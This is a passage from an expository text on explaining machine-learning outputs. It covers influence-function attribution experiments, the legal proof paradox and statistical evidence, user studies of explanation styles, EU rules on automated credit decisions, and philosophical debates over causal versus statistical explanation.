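Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models by removing groups of training sentences rather than one example at a time. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the test sentences that only the model trained on all the text got right, since the removed sentences evidently mattered for these. Then they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

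Up to 86% of the top ten had the relevant pattern for quantifiers after "there are". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was only 30%, while a standard search method that ranks sentences by shared words reached 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names in one set of models and 26% in another.

The low figures for facts may understate how well the method works. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not count these as successes. But Nadkarni and colleagues had to replace documents containing either name to stop a model from learning a fact, so sentences with one name may be causes too. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high scores to a step in the calculation that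 favours very short texts.

Influence scores also depend on which alternative the output is compared with. To explain why a model prefers "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself", Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the second from its influence on the first. For reflexives and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, the influence on the correct sentence alone did not reliably pick out the relevant text. Presumably it was also high for training sentences that helped with what the two versions have in common.

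Their models are tiny by current standards, and they trained only one network per setting. But they cite a similar problem in larger models. Ruis and colleagues (2025), using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Different methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data, and suggests that the account given by a single type of method may be incomplete.

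### One example among millions

A single training example can affect a single output. If only one web page gives the birthplace of a minor poet and a chatbot repeats it, removing that page would probably change the answer. Elazar and colleagues' first shortcut, repeating a name from an identical sentence, is a related case. Its estimated effect was small on average but 42 points for questions about people's religion.

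Most outputs depend on many more examples. Suppose 1,000 training cases have the same inputs, 900 of them labelled A and 100 labelled B, and a simple model gives any new case with those inputs the majority label. Removing one A case leaves 899 against 100 and doesn't change the label, but removing 801 leaves 99 against 100 and changes it to B. No single case passes the but-for test, although the A cases together determined the label.

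Each A case is what philosophers call an *INUS condition*. *Lost in translation*, a paper on causation in complex systems such as the brain, describes this as an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Any 101 of the A cases would be sufficient, because they would outnumber the 100 B cases. Each case is necessary within its set of 101, but the set is unnecessary because another 101 would do as well. By this definition, all 900 A cases are relevant, which is a good reason not to single out any of them. The proportional explanation is that A labels outnumbered B labels.

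The effect of removing a group of training examples isn't always the sum of the effects of removing each one. Suppose the model outputs the share of A, which is 0.9, instead of a label. Removing one A case lowers the share by about 0.0001. Multiplying that by 800 predicts a fall of 0.08, but removing 800 A cases leaves 100 of each label and lowers the share to 0.5, a fall of 0.4. Each removal lowers the share more than the last, because fewer A cases are left. Adding up influence-function scores computed separately for each example would produce the same error, so testing whether the 900 labels mattered requires estimating the effect of removing many of them at once.

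## Group statistics and reasons about one person

Even when a pattern in the training data caused an output, the person affected may not accept the pattern as a reason. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its model refused her because 80% of people with her income and credit history fail to repay. The figure may be true and the model may rely on it, but she can reply that it describes other people. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) quote a participant who thought it unfair to judge a man by comparing him with others, because "he isn't the same person". Philosophers of law have discussed a similar objection to statistical evidence in court for decades.

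### The proof paradox

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of a bus accident. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody identified the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The *proof paradox* is that courts accept the testimony but typically won't find the company liable on its market share alone, although the probability that it owned the bus is the same.

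The paradox also arises at much higher probabilities. Suppose a thousand people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. John was there, so it is 99% probable that he is a gatecrasher. Convicting him on that figure seems wrong, even though an equally reliable video seems like enough to convict him.

The eyewitness's evidence is statistical too, since about thirty of every hundred buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses belong to someone else. The market share must therefore lack something other than a high probability, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

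### A causal link to the case

In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, a cab forces a Mrs. Smith off the road at night, and Red Cab operates six in ten of the cabs in town. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that evidence is about the individual, or *individualized*, if it has an appropriate causal connection with the fact in dispute. She describes three such connections:

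- A witness says the cab looked red. If it was red, that would explain why it looked red to him.
- Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of its cabs caused the accident.
- A drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, shortly afterwards. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Red Cab's share of the cabs has no such connection with the accident. But Thomson doesn't exclude all statistics. If the racial makeup of an organisation's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, that suggests an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the difference and the organisation's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

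By this standard, the density network's output is individualized evidence about the woman's breast tissue. Dense tissue makes parts of the scan bright, and the brightness leads the network to output "dense". The output is individualized even though the network learned what brightness indicates from other women's scans, just as a witness's report that this cab was red is individualized even though the witness learned to recognise red from other objects.

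A loan prediction is harder to classify, because a future default can't have caused anything in the application. A low income may count as individualized evidence, like the party, if it would make repayment harder. A missed payment last year may count if an insecure job caused it and would also cause the default. A postcode that is only correlated with default is more like Red Cab's market share. Whether a refusal rests on individualized evidence therefore depends on which inputs the model used and on what causes default.

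Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, takes the stricter view that a calibrated score, which reflects only how common a property is among people with the same features, doesn't justify a belief about an individual. He compares it to a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and the only evidence against Hank is that he was in the yard. He argues that nobody should allocate loans, child-protection visits or specialist eye examinations on such evidence alone.

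The eye examination is Holm's weakest example. The software checks an image of the patient's retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, which are caused by the disease, whereas a prisoner's presence in the yard is not an effect of having attacked the guard. Holm's comparison works better for loans, where some inputs may only place the applicant in a group.

A bank could answer the applicant's complaint by adding inputs, which *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes as one way to make a rule more individualized. More inputs narrow the reference class, but so would an irrelevant input such as shoe size. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) reports Frederick Schauer's reply that even a test score is a form of generalisation. On that view, people who say they object to generalisations may object only to imprecise ones. Imprecision can't fully explain the objection,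 though, because the figure against John is very precise.

### Sensitivity to the truth

Enoch and colleagues use counterfactuals instead. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus's market share would have been the same. A finding is therefore sensitive if it is based on the testimony but not if it is based on the market share.

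A network can fail this test even if it processes every person's inputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 spectators at another event are gatecrashers, and a network receives one image of each spectator. Suspicious-looking images are three times as common among gatecrashers as among ticket-holders, and the other images are three times as common among ticket-holders. If the training data had the same 90% base rate, the odds worked out earlier for labels A and B apply, and a well-calibrated network labels everyone a gatecrasher. If the training data had contained equal numbers of each group, the network would label only the people with suspicious-looking images as gatecrashers.

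| | Trained on 90% gatecrashers | Trained on equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket-holders labelled gatecrashers | 100 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Gatecrashers labelled ticket-holders | 0 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| All errors | 100 | 250 |

The network in the middle column makes fewer errors, but it would have given John the same label if he had bought a ticket. The other network is somewhat sensitive, since it correctly labels three quarters of the ticket-holders.

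Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should give up accuracy for the sake of sensitivity. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that is less likely to convict the innocent, and they regard choosing the first as a kind of fetishism. In the table, though, the network with fewer errors overall accuses more innocent people. Recht (2025) observes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that statistical prediction beats human judgement under certain conditions, one of which is that people evaluate the decisions only on average, which a ticket-holder has little reason to do.

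Enoch and colleagues distrust statistics in court because of how they affect incentives. If a court would convict John whether or not he bought a ticket, the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a model that refuses everyone in a group gives those people no reason to build a better credit history.

Sensitivity is harder to assess for a loan because it depends on why the applicant would have repaid. If she would have repaid because her income was higher, the model would have received a different income figure and might have approved her. If she would have repaid because her sister helped, which no input records, the model would still have refused her. Someone has to decide which of these possibilities is closer to what actually happened.

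*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both criteria. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend a clarified version of their own criterion. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, stress the problem of misleading evidence. If a witness names Red Cab by mistake, no red cab caused his testimony, so a judge would already have to know who was responsible to tell whether the testimony was individualized.

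Schmidt and colleagues prefer Martin Smith's notion of *normic support*, on which evidence supports a claim if the claim's being false despite the evidence would need more explanation than its being true. If a video showed an innocent man attacking a guard, that would need an explanation, such as tampering. If Hank was the one prisoner who stood aside, that would need no such explanation, because one of the prisoners did. They conclude that software predicting whether an offender will reoffend supplies bare statistics, while software matching DNA may supply individualized evidence. Ross rejects any blanket ban on bare statistics, citing lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence in which such statistics were decisive.

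These criteria concern whether evidence supports a belief about a person, which is a separate question from whether a fact explains a network's output. In the three-input network, X₃ = 1 is excellent evidence about the target, because Y causes X₃ and X₃ would have been −1 if Y had been −1. But X₃ doesn't explain the output, because its weight is zero. Conversely, if the bank's model gave a large weight to the applicant's postcode, the postcode may explain the refusal and still be poor evidence about her. She may then be right that the bank had no good reason concerning her, even though its explanation is correct.

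### What people say about different explanations

Binns and colleagues tested how people respond to explanations of automated decisions. They wrote short cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, frozen bank accounts and overbooked flights, each with a bad outcome for the person concerned, and compared four styles of explanation:

- *Input influence* lists the inputs and how strongly each counted for or against the person.
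- *Sensitivity* gives the change in an input that would have changed the decision. It is a counterfactual explanation, and has nothing to do with sensitivity to the truth.
- *Case-based* describes the most similar person in the training data. For instance, the insurer tells Sarah about Claire, a customer with a similar driving record who had an accident the following year.
- *Demographic* gives the rate of each outcome among people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

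Nineteen people discussed the cases in a laboratory study. Some objected to any statistical inference about a person, while others asked only whether the sample was large enough. One complained that a demographic figure gave "no information you can do anything with".

In an online experiment, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In another, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and they judged the process less fair, and the factors less appropriate, after case-based explanations than after sensitivity ones.

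In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used a real model instead of invented decisions. The model, a logistic regression rather than a neural network, predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, and race was one of its inputs. They generated the same four explanation styles automatically, but their case-based style usually gave the percentage of defendants with identical features who had the predicted label. Each of 160 online workers saw one style and rated the fairness of six predictions, two of which would have changed if the defendant's race had been different.

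Participants rated those two as less fair, and the gap was larger with the sensitivity and case-based styles, which are about the individual prediction, than with the other two styles. Telling participants that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white lowered ratings most clearly among those who already thought it unfair to use race. Case-based explanations again got the lowest ratings overall, but the differences were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06 and 0.08).

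Neither experiment shows that people reject frequencies as such. Demographic explanations, which consist entirely of frequencies, did better than case-based ones in the second experiment, and one participant said that the reoffending rate among people with more than ten convictions "justifies the prediction". Fairness ratings are also a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because a sensitivity explanation that reveals the role of race *should* make the prediction seem less fair.

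Tim Miller's survey of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people find causes more effective than probabilities in explanations, and that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless it comes with its own causal explanation. Under that condition, someone could reply that radiologists had labelled most similar scans as dense, as long as they also explained how those labels shaped the network's weights. But the survey's claim is about which explanations satisfy people, not which are true.

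### What European law requires

A person who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that is true of the system that made it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that meant.

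The EU's highest court ruled in case C-203/22 in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judgment, quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The court also accepted that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to inform her. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

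"Actually applied" implies a causal test. The test excludes an input like X₃, however well X₃ predicts the output, and a similar customer whom someone looked up afterwards. It allows some group statistics. If a scoring system works by looking up the default rate of the applicant's group, that rate is part of the procedure, and an honest explanation has to mention it.

An explanation of what result different data would have produced most naturally describes an intervention on the inputs, since the data are what the system read. But the wording doesn't rule out an upstream intervention, or specify which of many possible changes CK should be told about. It is also unclear what the company should tell her if the refusal was overdetermined.

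Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a separate right to people significantly affected by a decision that an organisation based on the output of certain high-risk systems. They can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The thing to be explained is the organisation's decision, and the network's output is only one possible cause of it. To describe the system's role, a bank would presumably have to say whether its loan officer would have refused the loan without the output, which is a counterfactual question. "Main elements" is vaguer, and a bank might argue that these are just the score and the cut-off, which would leave the applicant without the reasons for her score.

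The date from which Article 86 applies is also uncertain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the amendments delay only some obligations and categories of system and leave the Act's general date unchanged. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the delay in the original proposal as covering Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the right may therefore already apply. However, Chapter III also contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so a refused applicant might struggle to rely on the right before December 2027.

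## Arguments for one relevance test and for several

European law asks which procedure a system actually applied, and so favours causes over correlations. Some philosophers go further and hold that statistics never explain an outcome except by way of its causes. Applied to a network, the argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of an output must cite something that made a difference to it.
2. If the output does not causally depend on a fact, that fact made no difference to it, however closely the two are correlated.
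3. So a statistical fact explains an output only if it reports a cause or points to one.

These steps come from different writers. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, defends the view that explanations work by citing difference-makers. Watson applies Woodward's test to models, as in the case of Jack's diagnosis. Salmon came close to the conclusion in the 1980s, when he treated statistical relations as evidence for the causes that explain an event, but by 1997 he required statistical relevance as well as causal processes.

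### Two kinds of difference

Salmon's 1971 model also requires facts that make a difference, but only to the outcome's probability. In the three-input network, X₃ makes a difference in Salmon's sense but not in Woodward's. Someone can accept that explanations cite difference-makers and still hold that correlations make a difference, so the argument needs a reason to prefer the causal sense.

Woodward finds one in the contrast between evidence and explanation. Physicists can calculate the gravitational constant from two masses, the distance between them and the force they exert on each other. These measurements are good evidence for the constant's value but don't explain why it has that value. Similarly, people can find out what the three-input network's output is by looking at X₃, but they need X₁ and X₂ to learn why it is +1. A defender of the statistical test could reply that this verdict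 on X₃ assumes what is in dispute. The gravitational example is harder to dismiss, because people accept it whatever they think about networks.

Woodward also denies that a probability below 1 can explain an outcome. A coin's composition and the way someone tosses it explain why heads has a certain probability, but not why the coin landed heads this time. On his view, the weights and the text explain why "harbour" had a probability of 0.2, but that probability doesn't explain why the sampler picked the word.

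Woodward considers an argument against this. Suppose someone claims that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, tosses it 1,000 times and gets exactly 700 heads. The result strongly supports the claim, even though the probability of exactly 700 heads would be only 0.0275 if the claim were true. If evidence could support only hypotheses that explain it, the claim would have to explain this improbable result. Woodward denies that evidence can support only hypotheses that explain it. Statistics textbooks teach people to test hypotheses without asking whether they explain the data, and scientists can judge a probabilistic theory by whether its probabilities are accurate. His reply removes one reason to believe in statistical explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that there is no such thing.

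Hicks and Wilson, in *How chance explains*, take a position in between. They hold that the setup of a chance process explains its outcome, while the chances mediate that explanation without being part of it. On this view, the explanation of "harbour" would include the text, the weights and the sampler, but not the 0.2. Woodward would object that the same setup could also have led to "port", and he thinks nothing can explain both of two incompatible outcomes.

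### Regression to the mean

Marc Lange argues that some explanations are statistical and not causal at all. *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations* (Lange 2022) defends them against the objection that they are either causal ones in disguise or not explanations. A leading example is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Suppose an engineer gives a chatbot many prompts, has it answer each one twice, and scores the answers. Each score is the sum of two independent parts. One depends on the prompt and is the same both times, while the other depends on the random draw of tokens and is new each time. Each part accounts for half the variance. If scores follow a bell curve and we measure them in standard deviations from the average, the correlation between first and second scores equals the prompt's share of the variance, 1/2. For a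 prompt whose first answer scored 2,

expected second score = 1/2 × 2 = 1.

When a prompt's first answer scores 2, half of that score is due to chance on average, so the second answers to such prompts average 1. The first answer has no effect on the second. The calculation also works in reverse, because prompts whose second answers scored 2 will have first answers that average 1. An engineer who overlooks this might rewrite the prompts that scored −2, see their scores rise to about −1, and credit the rewriting, although the scores would have risen that much without it.

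A single prompt might score 2 the first time and 0.4 the second. Among prompts with a first score of 2, the second scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − 1/4), or about 0.87, so roughly one prompt in eight scores at least 2 again. The calculation applies equally to a prompt that fell to 0.4 and one that rose to 2.3, so it doesn't explain either result. Lange agrees, since he holds that only collective facts have really statistical explanations. An explanation of the second answer itself would have to cite the prompt, the weights and the draw. His examples therefore don't weaken the causal argument for single outputs.

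Statistical explanations do threaten the case for a single test when they explain facts about many outputs, such as the expected drop from 2 to 1. The philosopher Roski maintains that supposed explanations of this kind are either causal or not explanations at all. In Roski's favour, the size of the drop depends on something the engineer can change. If she reused the same seed, the second answer would repeat the first and the score would not drop. If the draw accounted for only a quarter of the variance, the expected second score would be 1.5. The explanation can therefore be used to answer what-if questions, as Woodward requires. But it doesn't describe how particular tokens affect scores, and the step from a correlation of 1/2 to an expected score of 1 is arithmetic. Lange thinks that a causal reading misses the insight such an explanation provides. A supporter of one test could accommodate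 the example by counting mathematical dependence as a way of making a difference, as Buijsman does for networks in general.

Philosophers who accept that regression explains something still disagree about whether causes could explain the same thing. Lange argues that one could in principle also explain the facts by listing the causal history of every case. Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, replies that Lange misunderstands the sense in which regression is independent of causes. Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015), in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, see explanations of the same autonomous kind in evolutionary genetics, and compare them with Francis Galton's account of regression in his work on heredity.

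For a thousand prompts with a first score of 2, the causal list would contain every seed and every token drawn. It would explain why the second scores averaged, say, 0.97. But only the regression calculation shows that almost any other thousand seeds would have given an average between 0.9 and 1.1. The list therefore seems to explain the actual average, while the calculation seems to explain why a drop of about this size was to be expected. Woodward would accept the calculation as an explanation of the probability that the average falls in that range, but not of the average itself.

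The calculation also leaves out the seeds on purpose, although they are relevant to the scores. *Drift and "Statistically Abstractive Explanation"* (2009) describes a form of explanation that requires people to omit factors that change an outcome's probability if those factors are extraneous to their project, whereas Salmon's 1971 rule requires every relevant factor. The remaining uncertainty comes from the omission, not from real chance, so it would be a mistake to treat the "noise" in the scores as an extra cause alongside the prompt and the seed.

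### Explanations as statistics of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, want researchers to think of explanations as summaries. A mean or a median summarises a large set of incomes, and an attribution score summarises a complicated function. They define a *statistic of a function* as anything of the form

F(*f*, D, *x*) = a short list of numbers,

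where *f* is the function that the network computes, D is a distribution of inputs and *x* is the input in question. Shapley values fit this definition, and so do counterfactual explanations, error rates and measures of fairness.

It may sound as though this makes every explanation statistical, but "statistic" here only means a summary. For the three-input network,

*f*(0, 1, 1) − *f*(0, −1, 1) = 1 − (−1) = 2

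is a statistic of the function and also the result of an input-level intervention on X₂. The correlation between X₃ and the output is another statistic of the same function. Since the definition covers both, it can't determine which of them explains the output.

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic also needs an *interpretation*, meaning a clear connection with something people want to know. Counterfactual explanations have one, because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. Many feature attribution methods do not. They are all meant to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. A statistic without an interpretation is likely to be misread. Scientists often mistake even the *p*-value, which has an interpretation, for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Similarly, a reader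 may think that an attribution of zero means that an input was irrelevant, which would be wrong for X₁ in the marked case.

One objection to treating explanations as statistics is that many claims about networks concern interventions. "The Texas features led the model to say Austin" means that changing those features would have changed the answer. This can't be established from any summary of ordinary runs, because nobody changed the features in those runs. Bordt and colleagues extend their view to mechanistic interpretability, and say that many of its methods "literally perform statistical research" on activations. That describes probes well but activation patching less well, because a researcher who patches an activation creates runs that would not otherwise have occurred. She can still summarise those runs in a statistic, so the objection doesn't refute the definition, but it does show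 that the important choice is which runs to summarise.

The definition also has trouble telling mechanisms apart. The loan program that checks income first and the one that always runs both checks compute the same function, so every statistic of that function is the same for both. Bordt and colleagues partly allow for this. They would replace the function in their definition with the network's parameters when an explanation method depends on how the network is built.

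They mainly advise asking which specific questions a statistic can answer, instead of whether it is "an explanation". The argument for several relevance tests starts from the same idea.

### Different questions about the same output

Watson recounts a well-known case of a model that sorted pneumonia patients by risk. It gave patients with asthma a low probability of death, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their risk. Suppose someone asks why the model rated a particular asthmatic patient as low-risk. There are at least three things they might want to know:

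- *About the model:* the entry for asthma lowered her score, and removing it would raise the score.
- *About the data:* in the training records, patients with asthma had died less often than the others.
- *About the world:* patients like her had survived more often because they received intensive care.

All of these answers can be true, and none can replace the others. A hospital that doesn't send asthmatics to intensive care needs the answer about the world, because the model would underestimate those patients' risk. An engineer who reads only that answer wouldn't know which entry to examine. On this argument, no single test could select the right facts for all the questions, because their correct answers differ.

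Explanations can still be objective. Watson borrows an account of information from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, on which a statement amounts to a question together with a yes or a no. "Is there beer in the fridge?" could be about this evening or about where someone usually keeps beer. Once the context, level of abstraction and purpose are clear, the answer depends only on the facts. Likewise, "Did X₂ matter to the output?" has an objective answer once someone has specified the intervention.

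Whether this conflicts with the argument for one test depends on how people would check the three answers about the asthmatic patient. They would check the answer about the model by changing the entry for asthma and running the model again. For the answer about the world, they would need evidence of what happens to asthmatics who don't receive intensive care. The answer about the data is a plain frequency if it only describes the records. But if it is meant to explain why the model learned to lower the score, it implies that different records would have led to a different model, which is a causal claim that retraining can test.

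All three explanations therefore have to pass a causal test, but they differ in what someone would change and where they would look for the effect. Watson can consistently say both that every attempt to interpret a model's outputs is causal and that questions about the model and the world need different methods. Even the conditional attribution scores he recommends for questions about the world are meant to help find its causal structure. For questions of this kind, the two arguments are compatible, because one concerns the kind of test an explanation must pass and the other concerns how to apply it.

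A purely statistical test suits questions about what to expect, such as "What will the model output for the next patient with asthma?" For the three-input network, X₃ is an ideal answer to such a question. Calling that answer an explanation would be misleading, because the person asking wants only a correct prediction.

Real disagreement remains over random draws and collective facts. Under Salmon's 1971 model, an improbable token counts as explained; Woodward would disagree even if both had the same question in mind. *Explanatory Schemas and the Process of Model Building* argues that Strevens and Lange both put too much emphasis on whether an explanation is causal or statistical. This seems right about regression to the mean, where the engineer can use the calculation correctly without deciding whether to call it causal or statistical. But the distinction matters for X₃, because someone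 who mistakes its correlation with the output for a cause will try to change the output by changing X₃, and fail.

Allowing several questions also makes it easier to evade the one that was asked. Suppose an applicant asks why the model refused her, and the bank tells her how often people like her default. That figure may correctly answer a question about the population, but it answers hers only if the model used it or learned from it. The person asking decides what the question is, so an objective answer to a different question doesn't help her.

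### Irrelevant premises in a deduction

Erasmus and colleagues avoid choosing between the tests by treating relevance as part of how good an explanation is. They therefore still count a deduction with an added premise about a hex as an explanation. They reject replacing the law with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", because this contradicts what we know about salt. But that reason does not rule out "all hexed salt dissolves", which is true and lets someone deduce that a given sample of hexed salt will dissolve.

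This leaves the deductive schema without a relevance test. An explanation of the three-input network's output could include the computer's serial number and still satisfy the schema. Requiring the deduction to use every premise would be a natural repair and would remove the serial number, but it would make the relevance of X₃ depend on which argument someone wrote down. An argument that starts from the weights 1, 1 and 0 would lose the premise X₃ = 1, because X₃ has a weight of 0, while an argument that starts from "the output is +1 whenever X₃ is +1" would keep it, because that deduction fails without it.

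Erasmus and colleagues grant that Woodward's account may help with relevance. They object to using it to decide what is explainable because it favours explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", and they don't want to disqualify an explanation for lacking those qualities. However, they do use a causal test in their account of *interpretation*, which they define as turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. They describe the most extreme local interpretations as identifying the features of one input that would change the output if someone intervened on them. On their view, then, a patient who had every weight and pixel value could already have an explanation of her result, but telling her which parts of the scan mattered would require a causal test.

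### Success in using the system

Páez also declines to look for a relevance test, but for a different reason. He thinks researchers should stop trying to define "explanation" for networks and aim instead at understanding, which he judges by what a person can do. He draws on philosophers of science who treat understanding as a skill. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why, because she can't connect the two through the greenhouse effect. Signs that someone understands a network include being able to repair, improve, profit from or game it.

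To help people understand a network, Páez prefers to use a *surrogate model*, which is a simple model that approximates the network, such as a short decision tree. A surrogate is never entirely true of the network, or it would be just as complicated. He holds that it only has to be "true enough" and "causal enough" for its purpose, and that spurious correlations are more tolerable in some contexts than in others.

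A correlation can therefore meet his standard for some purposes. A surrogate for the three-input network could have a single rule, that the output equals X₃. It predicts the output correctly in all four possible cases, so anyone who bets on the output using it will profit every time. But someone who tries to change the output by overwriting X₃ will fail, and the surrogate's predictions will go wrong if X₃ stops copying Y. A surrogate that adds X₁ and X₂ succeeds in both situations.

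Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, two of the philosophers Páez follows, have a stricter standard than he does. They equate understanding with the ability to infer correctly what would happen if things were different, which the rule about X₃ doesn't provide. Páez includes this ability but doesn't limit successful use to it. His standard therefore agrees with the causal test when people want to change something and with the statistical test when they only want to predict. People still have to choose between the tests, which they do by deciding what to use the network for.

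An advantage of his standard is that researchers can measure whether an explanation meets it. Páez cites an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues (2021) asked people to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice, and to predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor but not predict new advice. Counterfactual explanations alone helped with neither task, compared with no explanation. In another experiment he cites, maps of the important regions of an image gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images.

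These results are evidence that the methods are poor ways to teach people how a system behaves. They are weaker evidence about whether a method correctly explains a single output, because predicting new cases requires knowing much more than why one case got its output. A patient might know which region of her scan led the network to output "dense" and still be unable to predict its output for another patient's scan.
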